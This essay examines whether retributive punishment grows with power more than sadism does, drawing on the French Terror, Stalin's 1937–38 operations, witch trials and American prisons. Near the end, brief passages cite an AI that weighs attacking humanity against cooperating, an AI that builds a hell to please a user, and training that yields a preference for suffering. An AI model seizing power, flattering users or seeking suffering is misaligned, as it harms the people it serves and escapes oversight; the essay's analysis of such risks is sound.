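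Forgiveness can also limit punishment. Since people seldom punish victims for being merciful, a victim may be able to end a case that a bystander couldn't. This helps less when the supposed victim is a nation, a revolution or God, because no particular person has the standing to forgive. But religions with a doctrine of hell also have traditions of mercy. Althaus and colleagues point out that many Christians believe God will eventually redeem everyone, and that Sufism, one of the oldest traditions in Islam, emphasizes mercy over retribution. A believer who wants to stop punishing can therefore appeal to his own faith without rejecting it.

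The fear of being accused next can either prolong the punishments or give people a reason to end them. While only a few people are at risk, each of them can protect himself by joining in. Once nearly everyone is at risk, joining in no longer makes anyone safe, and even people who approve of the punishments have a reason to want them to end. They still have to find out that others feel the same way, which is hard if saying so is an offence. If everyone also overestimates how angry the others are, as Twitter users seem to, a group could go on punishing people after most of its members privately want to stop.

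### Would a group of sadists do the same?

A sadist like the first guard doesn't need a broader definition of crime, because he doesn't need his victims to be guilty. If the second guard's superiors decide that laziness deserves a flogging, the first guard would already have been happy to flog the lazy. Comparison might even make him easier to please. If he rarely hears a prisoner scream, a groan may begin to sound like one, although nobody has tested this.

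Competition and approval could affect sadists as well. A group of guards who all enjoy cruelty might talk one another into worse things than any of them would do alone, and admire whoever came up with the ideas. Täubner, the SS officer who showed his photographs to his wife and friends, evidently expected some people to be impressed. But outside such a group, a sadist can expect much less approval than someone who condemns wrongdoers.

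The two groups differ most clearly in how they treat members who won't take part. Althaus and colleagues describe malevolent people as generally self-centred, while many fanatics will make sacrifices or even die for their cause. A sadist therefore has little reason to go to any trouble to punish a colleague who stays at home, and he may be glad to have the prisoner to himself. Cruel groups do sometimes force reluctant members to join in, perhaps so that they can't inform on the others. But the first guard will probably just think a friend who would rather play cards is bad company, whereas a colleague of the second guard who says the same may have his name taken down for punishment.

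## Why have campaigns of mass punishment ended?

If moralized punishment is open-ended, large campaigns should rarely end because the punishers think everyone has had what they deserved. They should usually end because they cost too much, because somebody defeats the punishers, or because the punishers start to fear for their own safety. A prison governor, for example, may stop the floggings because he has run out of money for guards or fears that the guards will turn on him next.

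Four campaigns offer a rough test: the French Terror, the Soviet mass operations of 1937–38, the European witch trials and the growth of American prisons since the 1970s. The relevant questions are how each campaign grew, whether it went beyond its first plan, what stopped it and what motivated it. Governments also punish people to frighten others, to get rid of a supposed danger or to win elections, and a campaign with those aims provides little evidence about retribution, however it ends.

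### The French Terror

In 1793, France's revolutionary government was at war with several neighbours and with rebels at home. Between that September and the following July, according to World History Encyclopedia, the authorities arrested hundreds of thousands of suspected counter-revolutionaries and guillotined 16,594 of them. Tens of thousands more died in massacres, or in prison awaiting trial.

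Nobody had set a number in advance, so these totals can't be compared with a plan. But the courts sped up and the definition of the crime widened. On 10 June 1794 (22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar), the National Convention passed a law that, according to Macmillan's *The Law of 22 Prairial*, removed the last legal protections for people accused of political crimes. They lost the right to a lawyer, and the only possible sentence was death. Enemies of the people now included anyone who spread false news or corrupted morals. The Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris sent about 1,250 people to the guillotine in the fourteen months before the law and nearly 1,400 in the seven weeks after it.

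Georges Couthon, who proposed the law, told the Convention that it was less a matter of punishing these enemies than of annihilating them. A retributivist wouldn't say that, because it makes the enemies' deaths more important than what they deserve. Couthon and his allies had reasons to be afraid, since would-be assassins had recently targeted two of the Revolution's leaders. Fear of invasion and revolt explains less of that summer's killing in Paris. Most of the Terror's death sentences came from regions with civil wars, but the killing in Paris peaked when French armies were winning.

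The law may even have been an attempt to end the Terror. In *The Law of Prairial and the Great Terror* (2012), a translated passage from his history of the Revolution, Jaurès argues that Maximilien Robespierre, the dominant figure in the government, wanted to finish the Terror by speeding it up. The prisons were too full, and he didn't feel able to open them. If Jaurès is right, Robespierre planned to stop once the last enemy was dead. But the law defined enemies so broadly that he could never have known when he had reached that point.

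Other politicians stopped Robespierre first. On 26 July, he told the Convention that there were conspirators among its members, but refused to name them all. Any deputy who had quarrelled with him had to assume he might be accused. Macmillan's *The Fall of Robespierre and the End of the Terror* explains that when Robespierre returned the next day, many deputies feared he would name them, so they shouted him down and had him arrested. His mistake was to threaten them all at once, when they were in the same room and could see that they weren't alone.

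The deputies repealed the Prairial law within a week, but they still wanted executions. In the three days after Robespierre's death, they sent more than a hundred of his friends, colleagues and supporters to the guillotine. In *Robespierre*, Linton calls this the biggest mass guillotining of the Revolution. In 1795, gangs in the south of France murdered several hundred people they associated with the Terror. Many of the killers had lost relatives to it, so revenge was probably a stronger motive for them than it had been for the judges in Paris.

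Some officials kept the Terror small from the start. Age of Revolutions' *Robespierre and Saint-Just Executed* (2026) describes how an envoy called Prieur ran it in the Morbihan, a part of Brittany with around 400,000 inhabitants. Prieur believed in the Revolution and had the power to kill its enemies. He estimated that he held between 1,500 and 2,000 prisoners, but there were no more than a handful of executions, despite repeated uprisings and assassinations.

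This local variety is one reason to be careful about treating the Terror as a single campaign with a single ending. Simonin, in *Actualité de la Terreur*, reports that some historians consider "the Terror" a label that Robespierre's enemies invented after his death to discredit everything he had done. It suited them to say that the killing had begun and ended with him, especially those who had helped with it.

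### Order No. 00447

The Soviet case is a better test because the government wrote down its plan. On 30 July 1937, Nikolai Ezhov, the head of Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, submitted an order against former kulaks (peasants whom the state considered rich), criminals and "other anti-Soviet elements". The order gave each region a quota for a first category of people, to be shot, and a second, to spend eight to ten years in a camp or prison. The figures below come from *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography of Ezhov.

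| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Death sentences | 75,950 | 386,798 |
| Other sentences | 193,000 | 380,599 |
| Length of the operation | 4 months | More than 15 months |

The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* reports that more recent research puts the number of people shot under this order even higher, at 443,220. On the older figures, the NKVD condemned five times as many people to death as it had planned. But the average rate exceeded the plan by much less, at about 25,000 a month instead of 19,000. Most of the excess came from the campaign running a year longer than planned.

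The NKVD ran further operations at the same time against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities with supposed links to hostile countries. These operations had no quotas. Courts and commissions condemned another 247,157 people to death in the course of them. The Polish operation was due to finish on 20 November 1937, but the leadership moved the deadline to 10 December, then to 1 January, 15 April and 1 August 1938. Arrests continued until that last date, and sentencing until mid-November.

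Regional officials kept asking for bigger quotas of victims. Ezhov's order invited these requests, and regional leaders concluded that not applying would make them look lazy or even disloyal. Soviet factory managers, as Gregory points out in *The Great Terror*, rarely asked for higher targets because they would then have to meet them. The Omsk region started with permission to shoot 1,000 people. By 10 December, its officials had condemned 11,050 to death and wrote to Moscow for approval of the last fifty.

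Jansen and Petrov also quote a regional chief who remembered his colleagues competing to report the highest numbers. An officer in Western Siberia recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy" when officers there heard that their province had come second in the country. This looks like a purity spiral in which provinces were ranked by their numbers. Ezhov encouraged it, telling one chief that it was "better too far than not far enough".

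Even a shortage of victims didn't end the demand for them. When Ezhov sent the NKVD chief in Belarus another allocation of old communists to arrest, the chief complained, "Where can I find them? There are no more left."

Historians disagree about how far this pressure from below drove the killing. J. Arch Getty argues that regional party secretaries, afraid of losing power in the coming elections, pushed Stalin into the mass operations. Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, replies that there is no evidence that the secretaries could dictate terms to Stalin, and that the level of terror rose and fell with orders from Moscow. Jansen and Petrov largely agree with Khlevniuk. They found that most regions stayed within their quotas, including the increases that eager local officials had requested and Moscow had approved.

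Probably few of these officials were retributivists. The stated aim was to remove enemies "once and for all" before a war. Decades later, Stalin's colleague Vyacheslav Molotov still said that the Soviet Union had no fifth column during the war because of 1937. He guessed that one or two out of every ten victims had been "wrongly caught", which he thought was acceptable. Ezhov reportedly told his regional chiefs that shooting an extra thousand people didn't matter much. Officials trying to remove possible traitors may accept innocent victims who ought to horrify anyone who cares whether people deserve their punishment.

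The order even covered former kulaks who had already served their sentences. Ezhov had earlier warned Stalin that the camps were releasing more than 60,000 people a month, most of whom had no job to go to. Like the letter-writer who provoked C. S. Lewis, he objected to their release. A retributivist would consider their punishment complete, but Ezhov thought that a man with a grievance against the state was dangerous whether or not he had been punished.

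Gregory doubts that ordinary NKVD officers believed in the plots, because they knew how they had obtained the confessions. He thinks most of them understood that they were doing wrong and expected to get away with it, or felt they had no choice. He is guessing about thousands of people, many of whom had grown up with Soviet propaganda. But if he's right, the officers' moral conviction contributed little to the campaign's fivefold growth.

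The halt came suddenly on 15 November 1938, when the leadership ordered the troikas, the three-man commissions that passed most of the sentences, to stop hearing cases. A resolution abolished them two days later. Gregory says in the Kyiv Post article *Russia's re-Stalinization* that this stopped about 1,400 executions a day.

Stalin didn't claim that the guilty had been fully punished. *Fall*, a later chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography, explains that the resolution approved of the operations' results, blamed the NKVD for excesses, and stated that the purge of spies and saboteurs was *not* complete. Stalin seems to have stopped because going on had become risky. Far Outliers' *Stalin's Great Terror and Its Mitigation* (2014), which reposts a passage from a history book, suggests that at this rate people would soon have begun to doubt that there could be so many enemies, and then to doubt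 the whole system.

Practical difficulties alone hadn't stopped the Soviet campaign. In October 1937, Georgia's prisons held more than 5,000 people still under investigation, and prisoners who shared cells were agreeing on how to refute the charges. According to the Hoover Institution, the local party chief, Lavrenti Beria, asked for and got a special troika to sentence prisoners faster, rather than asking to arrest fewer people. Robespierre had responded to full prisons in much the same way.

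Not everyone obeyed the halt at once. On 28 and 29 November, officers in Crimea shot 770 people, and their chief took part in shooting 553 of them. The new leadership arrested him for carrying on. But he was an exception. The campaign had killed more than half a million people, yet it stopped almost everywhere within a couple of weeks because one man ordered it to. That is hard to explain if the people running it had an insatiable desire to punish.

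### Witches and appeal courts

Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, European courts tried roughly 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them, according to the historian Brian Levack's *The Witch-Hunt in Early Modern Europe*. No government planned this total. Many places held a trial or two in a generation, and a few killed hundreds of people in a handful of years.

The large witch hunts grew mainly through torture. Judges believed that witches met in groups, so anyone who confessed had to name others who had attended. In 1628, Johannes Junius, a mayor of the German city of Bamberg, smuggled a letter out of prison to his daughter. He wrote that he was innocent, and that the executioner had begged him to invent a confession because he wouldn't survive the torture otherwise. After he confessed, his interrogators made him go through the city in his mind, street by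 street, and name people who lived there. If each prisoner names three others, and the court believes him, a single arrest can lead to 81 more at the fourth step.

The belief that victims deserved their punishment probably mattered more in the witch hunts than in Stalin's police. Imperial law from 1532 reserved burning for witches who had harmed somebody and left the punishment of the others to the judge. In 1572, Saxony extended burning to anyone who made a pact with the Devil, even if they had hurt no one, which made the offence one against God. But villagers who accused a neighbour were usually afraid of her, because they thought she had killed a child or a cow and would do it again. Some rulers also took the property of the people they burned.

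The historian Erik Midelfort found that large witch hunts in south-western Germany often collapsed in a crisis of confidence. The first suspects tended to be poor old women, whom the judges found easy to believe guilty. As the lists of names grew, they included merchants, officials and the judges' own wives. The judges could then conclude either that the Devil had recruited much of the town or that torture produced false confessions. As in the fall of Robespierre, the punishers stopped when the danger reached people like themselves. But judges who realised that their method couldn't identify the guilty had a retributivist's reason to stop as well as a selfish one.

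Judges further away often reached this conclusion sooner. From 1624, the Parlement of Paris, the highest court for much of France, automatically reviewed witchcraft sentences from lower courts, and it overturned or reduced most of the death sentences. In Bamberg, relatives of the victims appealed to the Holy Roman Emperor, who ordered the bishop to let the accused defend themselves and to stop seizing their property. An approaching Swedish army also helped end that hunt.

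The clearest example comes from Spain. In 1610, inquisitors at Logroño sentenced eleven people to burn for witchcraft, five of whom had already died in prison. One of the inquisitors, Alonso de Salazar Frías, then spent months travelling through the region offering pardons. More than 1,800 people, most of them children, confessed to him. He compared their stories, had supposed witches' ointments tested on animals, and found no proof of a single act of witchcraft. In 1614, his superiors adopted such strict rules of evidence that the Inquisition almost stopped executing witches.

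Salazar stopped because he no longer thought the suspects were guilty. He wasn't short of money, and nobody had defeated him or accused him of witchcraft. A sadist in his position would have welcomed the 1,800 confessions. No longer believing in the suspects' guilt is different from thinking they have suffered enough, but it can also end moralized punishment without exhaustion.

### American prisons

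In 1972, American state and federal prisons held about 200,000 people. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the number peaked at just over 1.6 million in 2009. Nobody had planned this increase either. In 1973, a national commission recommended building no new prisons for adults.

The sharp rise in crime in the 1960s and 1970s can't explain most of the later growth in imprisonment. A 2014 report by the National Research Council found that, between 1980 and 2010, courts became more likely to send an arrested person to prison, and prisoners stayed there longer. Legislators passed laws that set minimum sentences for drug offences or imposed life sentences for a third serious crime.

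The political scientist Peter Enns argued in *The Public's Increasing Punitiveness and Its Influence on Mass Incarceration in the United States* (2014) that voters drove much of the rise in incarceration. He combined decades of survey questions about subjects such as the death penalty and the harshness of courts into one measure of how tough people wanted the state to be. This measure predicted changes in the incarceration rate even after he controlled for crime, drug use, inequality and the party in power. He estimated that about 20 per cent fewer incarcerations would have occurred if punitiveness had stopped rising in the mid-1970s. Congress also tended to pay more attention to crime after the public became more punitive, rather than before.

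Others think that politicians led and voters followed. In *Making Crime Pay* (1997), the sociologist Katherine Beckett argued that public concern about crime and drugs rose after politicians and the media started campaigning about them. Politicians may have led at some times and voters at others. A candidate who wins votes by promising longer sentences has a motive to promise them regardless of what any prisoner deserves, and his opponent then has a reason to promise even longer ones.

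Enns's measure doesn't separate retribution from fear, because someone may want harsher courts either to make burglars suffer or to keep them from burgling. Punitiveness rose while crime was high and started falling in the mid-1990s, soon after crime did. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the criminal justice system wasn't tough enough dropped from 83 per cent in 1992 to 41 per cent in 2020. It went back up to 58 per cent in 2023, after murders had risen sharply during the pandemic. These shifts suggest that fear played a part, because people who wanted only to see offenders get their deserts would have had no obvious reason to change their minds so much.

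This doesn't fit the argument well, at least as a description of ordinary voters. Their demand for punishment fell when they had less to fear, without anyone having to defeat them first. But the prison population kept growing for about fifteen years after the public mood had turned, partly because people were still serving the long sentences that earlier voters had wanted.

Costs and court rulings also contributed to the decline. After the financial crisis of 2008, several states looked for savings in their prison budgets. In 2011, the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to reduce prison overcrowding so severe that prisoners were dying for lack of medical care. The number of prisoners then fell much faster during the pandemic, mainly because courts closed and sent fewer people to prison. It reached about 1.2 million in 2021 and rose slightly to 1.25 million by the end of 2023.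 The imprisonment rate is still about four times what it was in 1972, so this campaign has shrunk but hasn't ended.

### The ten worst atrocities

Four cases are very few, but a larger count seems to support the argument. Althaus and colleagues identified 116 episodes since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68 per cent of the deaths in all 116, and Althaus and colleagues consider fanaticism a major driver of eight of those ten. They attribute the other two, Leopold's Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to competition between great powers, respectively.

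They included only intentional killing, which leaves out accidental famines, because they wanted to learn what people are trying to do. They counted an atrocity as fanatical if fanaticism seemed to be among its handful of most important causes. The same atrocity could also have other important causes, such as greed, fear or a leader's personality, and a similar count for fear might well reach eight out of ten too. They also made debatable choices about what counts as one event, such as splitting the Second World War into three.

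Fanatics don't always aim to punish, either. The leaders of the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China wanted to rid the world of demons, and the SS judges who condemned Täubner's cruelty approved of killing Jews who had not been individually accused of a crime. The tally is therefore much stronger evidence that ideology makes mass killing easier, as Solzhenitsyn claimed, than that retribution does.

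Critics have also objected that conquerors can kill on the same scale without thinking their victims evil. The thirteenth-century Mongols, who wanted an empire, may have killed tens of millions of people, although medieval figures are unreliable. By this argument, removing all fanaticism from history would have prevented Hitler's atrocities but not Genghis Khan's. If so, the beliefs of the strong may matter less than how much stronger they are than everyone else.

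Some historians think Genghis Khan came to believe that heaven had granted him the right to rule the world, so that anyone who resisted was an enemy of heaven. But his empire tolerated many religions, which would be unusual for a fanatic. A better reply is that conquerors usually have a reason to stop killing people who surrender, because they can tax the survivors. The Mongols often spared cities that submitted, but they then moved on to the next one, and the desire to rule the world has no more natural a stopping point than the desire to punish it. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between retribution and sadism, but it does show that duty isn't the only motive that can sustain a military campaign for decades.

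### Cases that nobody remembers

Althaus and colleagues' list also starts in 1800, which leaves out the Mongols and most of the deaths in the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which they say killed more than 15 million people. Slave traders wanted money, and a list that went back a thousand years would give greed and conquest a larger share and would probably make fanaticism look less exceptional.

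The four campaigns here are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having grown. If a town punishes three looters after a riot and everybody goes home satisfied, historians are unlikely to write about how it ended. To find out how often punishers stop because they think justice has been done, we would have to pick campaigns at a stage when they were all still small and trace how each one ended.

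At least one large effort did get to the end of its list. In 1993 the United Nations set up a tribunal for crimes committed during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. It charged 161 people, including a former president, and closed in 2017 after accounting for all of them. The Security Council had also been pressing it to finish, partly because of the cost, and thousands of lesser suspects were left to local courts, so this wasn't purely a case of completion. But unlike Robespierre or Ezhov, the tribunal's prosecutors could tell when they had finished, because they had to charge named people with particular crimes and prove the charges.

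## Would punishment grow with the punisher's power?

A punisher who wants to inflict a fixed amount of suffering will eventually level off, though later than a sadist would. For such a punisher, the claim that moralized punishment grows with power holds only up to a point. With ten times the money, the Yugoslavia tribunal might have charged some of the lesser suspects it left to local courts, but with a thousand times the money it would have run out of suspects.

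### A budget for each guard

Suppose the governor gives each guard his own prison and a budget to spend as he likes, and one unit of suffering always costs one unit of money.

The first guard enjoys cruelty, but each unit gives him less pleasure than the one before. After he has bought *x* units, the next is worth 100/*x* times as much to him as the wine he could buy with the same money. After ten units, the next is worth ten times as much as the wine. After a hundred, the two are worth the same to him, so he stops there, however rich he is.

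The second guard believes that *N* people are guilty and that each deserves *d* units of suffering, so he aims for a total of *T* = *N* × *d*. If *N* is one million and *d* is 10, *T* is 10 million. He spends everything he has on punishment until he reaches that total, so a budget of one thousand buys a thousand units and one million buys a million. With a billion, he buys 10 million units, stops, and has 990 million left over.

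The table also includes a sadist who always spends 1 per cent of his money on cruelty and a punisher who wants as much deserved suffering as possible.

| Budget | First guard | Sadist who spends 1 per cent | Second guard | Punisher with no total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 100 | 10 | 1 thousand | 1 thousand |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 thousand | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10 million | 10 million | 1 billion |
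| 1 trillion | 100 | 10 billion | 10 million | 1 trillion |

The argument is right that raising the guards' budgets from a thousand to a million makes no difference to the first guard's victims and multiplies the second guard's punishments by a thousand. But the first guard stops only because he never tires of wine. If he tires of wine as quickly as he tires of cruelty, he will divide his money between them, and his spending on cruelty will rise with his budget even though each unit pleases him less. The sadist who spends 1 per cent of his budget on cruelty matches the second guard at a billion and inflicts a thousand times as much suffering at a trillion. So premise 1 shows that sadism levels off only if the pleasure of cruelty also fades faster than the sadist's other pleasures, or stops altogether.

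The second guard would go on past 10 million only if *d* had no limit, a view some theologians have defended, or if more people became guilty, as might happen in a purity spiral. Even then, the suffering he inflicts may grow with time rather than with power. If 10,000 more people become guilty every year, he inflicts another 100,000 units a year, which adds up to another 10 million after a century. But he would inflict the same 100,000 a year whether he had the power to inflict a billion units or a trillion. Similarly, if a million people each deserve one unit a year forever, he inflicts a million units a year and has no use for the power to inflict more.

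The punisher will punish more as his power grows only if he thinks the guilty can never suffer intensely enough, or if he keeps finding more guilty people. Conquest is one way to find them. If he thinks one person in a hundred is guilty, he has a million people to punish in a country of a hundred million, and about 80 million if he rules the world.

### Do punishers have a total in mind?

The second guard is unusually precise about what he wants. Real punishers might be more like the punisher who has no fixed total in mind, if moral aims can use as many resources as some writers think.

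In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't be sure it would. Whether it would attack depends on how much it expects to gain from fighting compared with cooperating. Shulman suggested that if people can't make AI reliably safe, they could at least build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy.

Suppose people offer an AI 1 per cent of the world's resources, while attacking would give it an even chance of getting everything or nothing. If 1 per cent is all it can use, fighting halves its chance of getting what it wants. But if doubling its resources always doubles their value to it, it can expect fifty times as much from fighting. The same reasoning applies to a human punisher. The second guard has no reason to risk 10 million to win a billion, unless some of the people he wants to punish are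 out of his reach.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites Shulman's paper for the claim that moral preferences are more scope-sensitive than selfish ones. This is plausible for a utilitarian but less so for a judge, whose moral aim is to give each offender the right sentence. Althaus and colleagues also argue that fanatics may be more scope-sensitive than other people, citing Hitler's thousand-year Reich, Osama bin Laden's desired global caliphate and the communist hope of world revolution. But these were ambitions to rule, and a person can want to rule the world without wanting to punish more people.

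Studies of punitive damages suggest that ordinary people don't have a clear total in mind. For *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge cases in which a company's product had injured somebody. The participants agreed closely about which companies had behaved worst and deserved the most punishment. When the researchers simulated juries of only men, only women, only rich people or only poor people from these answers, the juries ranked the cases similarly. But the amounts of money they thought the companies should pay varied enormously.

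In *The outrage heuristic* (2024), Sunstein illustrates the problem using juries that rate outrage from 0 to 6. Juries that all rate a company's behaviour a 4 might make it pay $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. People know roughly what a 4 means because the scale stops at 6, but dollar amounts have no upper limit. People have the same trouble when researchers ask them to put a number on the brightness of a light without first showing them a reference light.

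Exxon paid for the 1997 study while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it stood to benefit from a finding that such awards are erratic. The researchers say the company is not responsible for their conclusions.

If these results apply to other punishments, the second guard may know only that theft deserves "fairly severe" punishment, and choose forty lashes because of what he is used to. His punishments could then grow with his power while his sense of justice stayed the same. If "fairly severe" means half of the worst punishment available, a thief gets forty lashes when the worst is eighty and four hundred when the worst is eight hundred. The research doesn't show that people set punishments this way, but it suggests that their feelings alone wouldn't stop them.

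Total punitive awards in San Francisco and Cook County, Illinois, grew from about $1 million in the early 1960s to $215 million in the early 1990s. Inflation, more lawsuits and richer companies could account for much of that growth. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein found that a company's size had a pronounced effect on awards. One explanation is that jurors want the company to suffer a certain amount and realize that a million dollars hurts a large company less than a small one. In that case, *d* stays the same, but inflicting it on a larger company takes more money.

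Other findings count against the idea that moral punishers are scope-sensitive. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that when jurors and survey respondents name a sum of money, they are mostly expressing how strongly they feel. This helps explain why the sums are insensitive to scope. Someone who hears about a thousand murders isn't a thousand times as angry as someone who hears about one, and probably wouldn't give up a thousand times as much to see the murderers punished.

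A sadist is unlikely to be a thousand times as pleased by a thousand victims either, so this insensitivity should limit both kinds of guard. But the second guard doesn't need strong feelings to keep going, because he is working through a list. If the list gets a hundred times longer, he can flog a hundred times as many people without being any angrier, provided he has enough assistants. A court or a police force can likewise respond to a larger number of cases even if its staff don't feel more strongly about them.

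More power would also let a government catch more offenders, and the effect on punishment depends on why it punishes. A government that only wants to deter theft can use milder penalties once it catches every thief, because a small fine that is certain can deter as well as a large one that is unlikely. In experiments by Sunstein and his colleagues, however, people awarded the same punitive damages whatever the chance of catching the wrongdoer, and a strong majority opposed lowering penalties when detection was likely. With perfect surveillance, a retributivist government would therefore punish many more people, each as severely as before. Its punishment would still be limited by the number of people who had done something wrong.

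### Thousand-year sentences

Technology could also let a punisher inflict suffering that he already thinks people deserve but has no way of inflicting today. In *Enhanced punishment* (2013), Rebecca Roache, a philosopher, wrote about a couple in Britain who had starved and beaten a four-year-old boy, Daniel Pelka, until he died. They had just received life sentences with a minimum of thirty years, which she called "laughably inadequate". She then described four ways to make such sentences harsher:

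- Drugs or other treatments could extend prisoners' lives, so that a life sentence lasted hundreds of years.
- If scientists could copy a human mind onto a computer, they could run it a million times faster than normal. The prisoner would experience a thousand years in about eight and a half hours.
- Prisons could use drugs or monotonous surroundings to make time seem to pass more slowly.
- Robots could replace human guards, who have an interest in keeping prisoners fairly content because contented prisoners are easier to manage.

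Many readers thought Roache wanted to torture people. In a follow-up, *The future of punishment* (2014), she explained that she didn't endorse any of these methods and was using them to raise philosophical questions. One is whether prison sentences should get longer as people live longer, just as fines have risen as people have become richer. A thirty-year sentence takes up three-eighths of an eighty-year life, and the same share of a thousand-year life is 375 years. Someone could support the longer sentence and believe he was only keeping punishment in proportion, even though *d*, measured in years, had risen more than twelvefold.

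Longer sentences aren't always worse, however. Roache points out that many American death row prisoners appeal to have their sentences changed to life imprisonment, so they evidently prefer the longer punishment. A murderer who lives for a thousand years in a tolerable prison might even consider himself lucky.

A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre suggests that life extension could bring punishments closer to what criminals deserve, by allowing them to serve very long sentences in full. American courts already hand down sentences of hundreds of years. If a judge means a thousand years literally, a prisoner who dies after thirty leaves 970 unserved. But many judges presumably choose such numbers to make sure that a prisoner never gets out, without expecting him to serve the full term.

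Roache doubts that philosophers will ever settle whether an uploaded mind would be the same person as the criminal or only a copy. If it is a different person, the second guard would be punishing someone innocent, while the first guard would have a victim either way. But if the second guard decides that a copy inherits the original's guilt, he can turn one murderer into a million and punish them all, so *N* would grow with his computing power. He could avoid this by holding that one murder deserves one punishment, however many copies of the murderer exist.

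One reader objected that nobody needs new technology to make punishment harsher, because whips, racks and starvation diets already exist. Britain doesn't use them because people think it would be wrong. This is a good objection to the idea that punishment always grows with the punisher's power, since rich countries could make their prisoners suffer far more than they do. Roache replied that there may be a gap between today's harshest sentences and inhumane treatment, and that technology could make punishments harsher within it. A society that would never bring back the rack might accept a 375-year sentence because it looks like an ordinary one.

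### Cheap suffering and mechanical helpers

Althaus and colleagues worry that advanced AI could let fanatics inflict extreme suffering on a vast scale, perhaps forever, at relatively small cost and without having to watch it.

Cheaper cruelty would affect the two guards differently than bigger budgets would. Suppose the price of a unit of suffering falls to a thousandth of what it was. The second guard can reach his total of 10 million with a budget of 10,000, but he still stops there. The first guard still spends about 100 on cruelty, but it buys 100,000 units of suffering instead of 100. So a sadist who would do no more harm if he got richer could do much more if cruelty got cheaper. But if a hundred victims give him as much pleasure as a hundred thousand, he may just spend less.

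AI could also take away the second guard's biggest advantage. Under premises 2 and 4, a sadist struggles to find helpers while a retributivist has plenty, but neither would need many if machines did the guarding, flogging and record-keeping. Althaus and colleagues write that one person or a small group with a sufficiently powerful AI might do enormous harm without controlling a state. They are thinking mainly of fanatics, but a sadist would gain more, because he has more trouble finding helpers. Moral support would still help a punisher get hold of such an AI.

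Powerful AI might also make punishment last longer by keeping the punisher in power. Surveillance and propaganda could make a revolt nearly impossible, and life extension could let a dictator rule indefinitely. Today, a campaign of punishment that nobody can stop may still end when its leader dies. The Gulag, for example, shrank quickly after Stalin's death.

More speculatively, an AI that was too eager to please might create a hell that nobody had asked for. Althaus and colleagues imagine a religious fanatic whose AI tries to make the world match his beliefs. He expects to see heaven and hell, so it builds both. The suffering here doesn't come from a desire to punish, since the believer thinks God already punishes people in hell. It's hard to say how likely this is, but an AI with strong principles against deceiving its users presumably wouldn't do it.

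### A sadist who cures his boredom

So far, the example has assumed that the first guard can't prevent his boredom. A sadist with enough power over his own brain might get rid of it, perhaps with a drug that made every flogging feel like the first. In the arithmetic above, he could raise the value of another unit of cruelty from 100/*x* to 100 million/*x* times the value of the wine. He would then stop at 100 million units, ten times the second guard's total.

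A sadist who has lost interest in cruelty might not want to restore it, since he has also lost one reason to do so. People who feel full after lunch rarely wish they were still hungry. But people who have lost interest in sex sometimes take drugs to restore it because they miss wanting it, and a sadist might do the same if he thinks of cruelty as part of who he is. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some malevolent people may still endorse their sadism after reflecting on it. Those people are the most likely to try to keep it from fading.

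The second guard has less reason to change himself in this way. If he made himself want to give each prisoner twenty units instead of ten, he would be making himself unjust by his present standards. He might remove his pity if he thought it was stopping him from doing his duty, but that would only help him reach his total. So if people learn to edit their own desires, sadism could become more open-ended than moralized punishment.

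An artificial sadist might never get bored. Buhler lists AI training that accidentally produces a preference for suffering among the ways sadism could gain influence. Since Buhler's definition of sadism doesn't require pleasure, such a system could want suffering without having any feeling that wears out. Premise 1 is a claim about human psychology, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for a machine.

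A sadist can also create new victims more easily than a retributivist can. If he could create conscious minds on a computer, he could use each one as a victim as soon as it existed. A retributivist would have to wait for them to do something wrong, and if he had designed them to do it, he would share the blame. Among retributivists, only one with no fixed total of punishment to deliver has a motive to create people in the hope that they will do wrong.

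Technology could also make sadists less dangerous by supplying realistic simulated victims who feel nothing. Some sadists may be content with these, as players with high sadism scores seem to be with violent games. The second guard wouldn't accept a simulated victim. If convincing simulations became cheap, sadists might cause less suffering as they became richer, even if they never got bored.

### Less to fear

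Powerful people might also punish less because they have less to fear. Americans' demand for harsher courts fell after crime did, so if a government made everyone safe, its citizens might lose interest in punishment. It could also prevent most crimes, which would leave few people to punish, and most retributivists would welcome that.

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) argues that as a society becomes safer and richer, cooperation becomes more advantageous and extra resources bring less benefit. Advanced civilizations may therefore have no reason to colonize whole galaxies, which could explain why we see no sign of aliens. If he's right, they may also have little reason to persecute anyone. But this is a theory about long-run evolutionary pressure, and one dictator can do a great deal of harm before any such pressure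 affects him. Returns also don't diminish for someone who values every extra unit of deserved suffering as much as the last.

Power doesn't reliably make rulers feel safe. Executions in Paris peaked when French armies were winning, and Stalin ordered the mass operations after he had defeated every serious rival in the party. A dictator who may be killed if he loses power has more to fear from a plot than an ordinary politician does. The objection is stronger for a public that feels safe than for a ruler who doesn't. It also applies only to punishment that comes from fear, and the second guard isn't afraid of his prisoners, so making him safer wouldn't shorten his list.

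### Reflection, trade and rivals

A powerful punisher might change his mind. Some proposals for AI would have it give people what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This might work well on the second guard, because he cares whether his prisoners are guilty and an AI could show him that some are innocent. It might also persuade him that nobody has the kind of free will that desert requires, a view that Althaus and colleagues hold.

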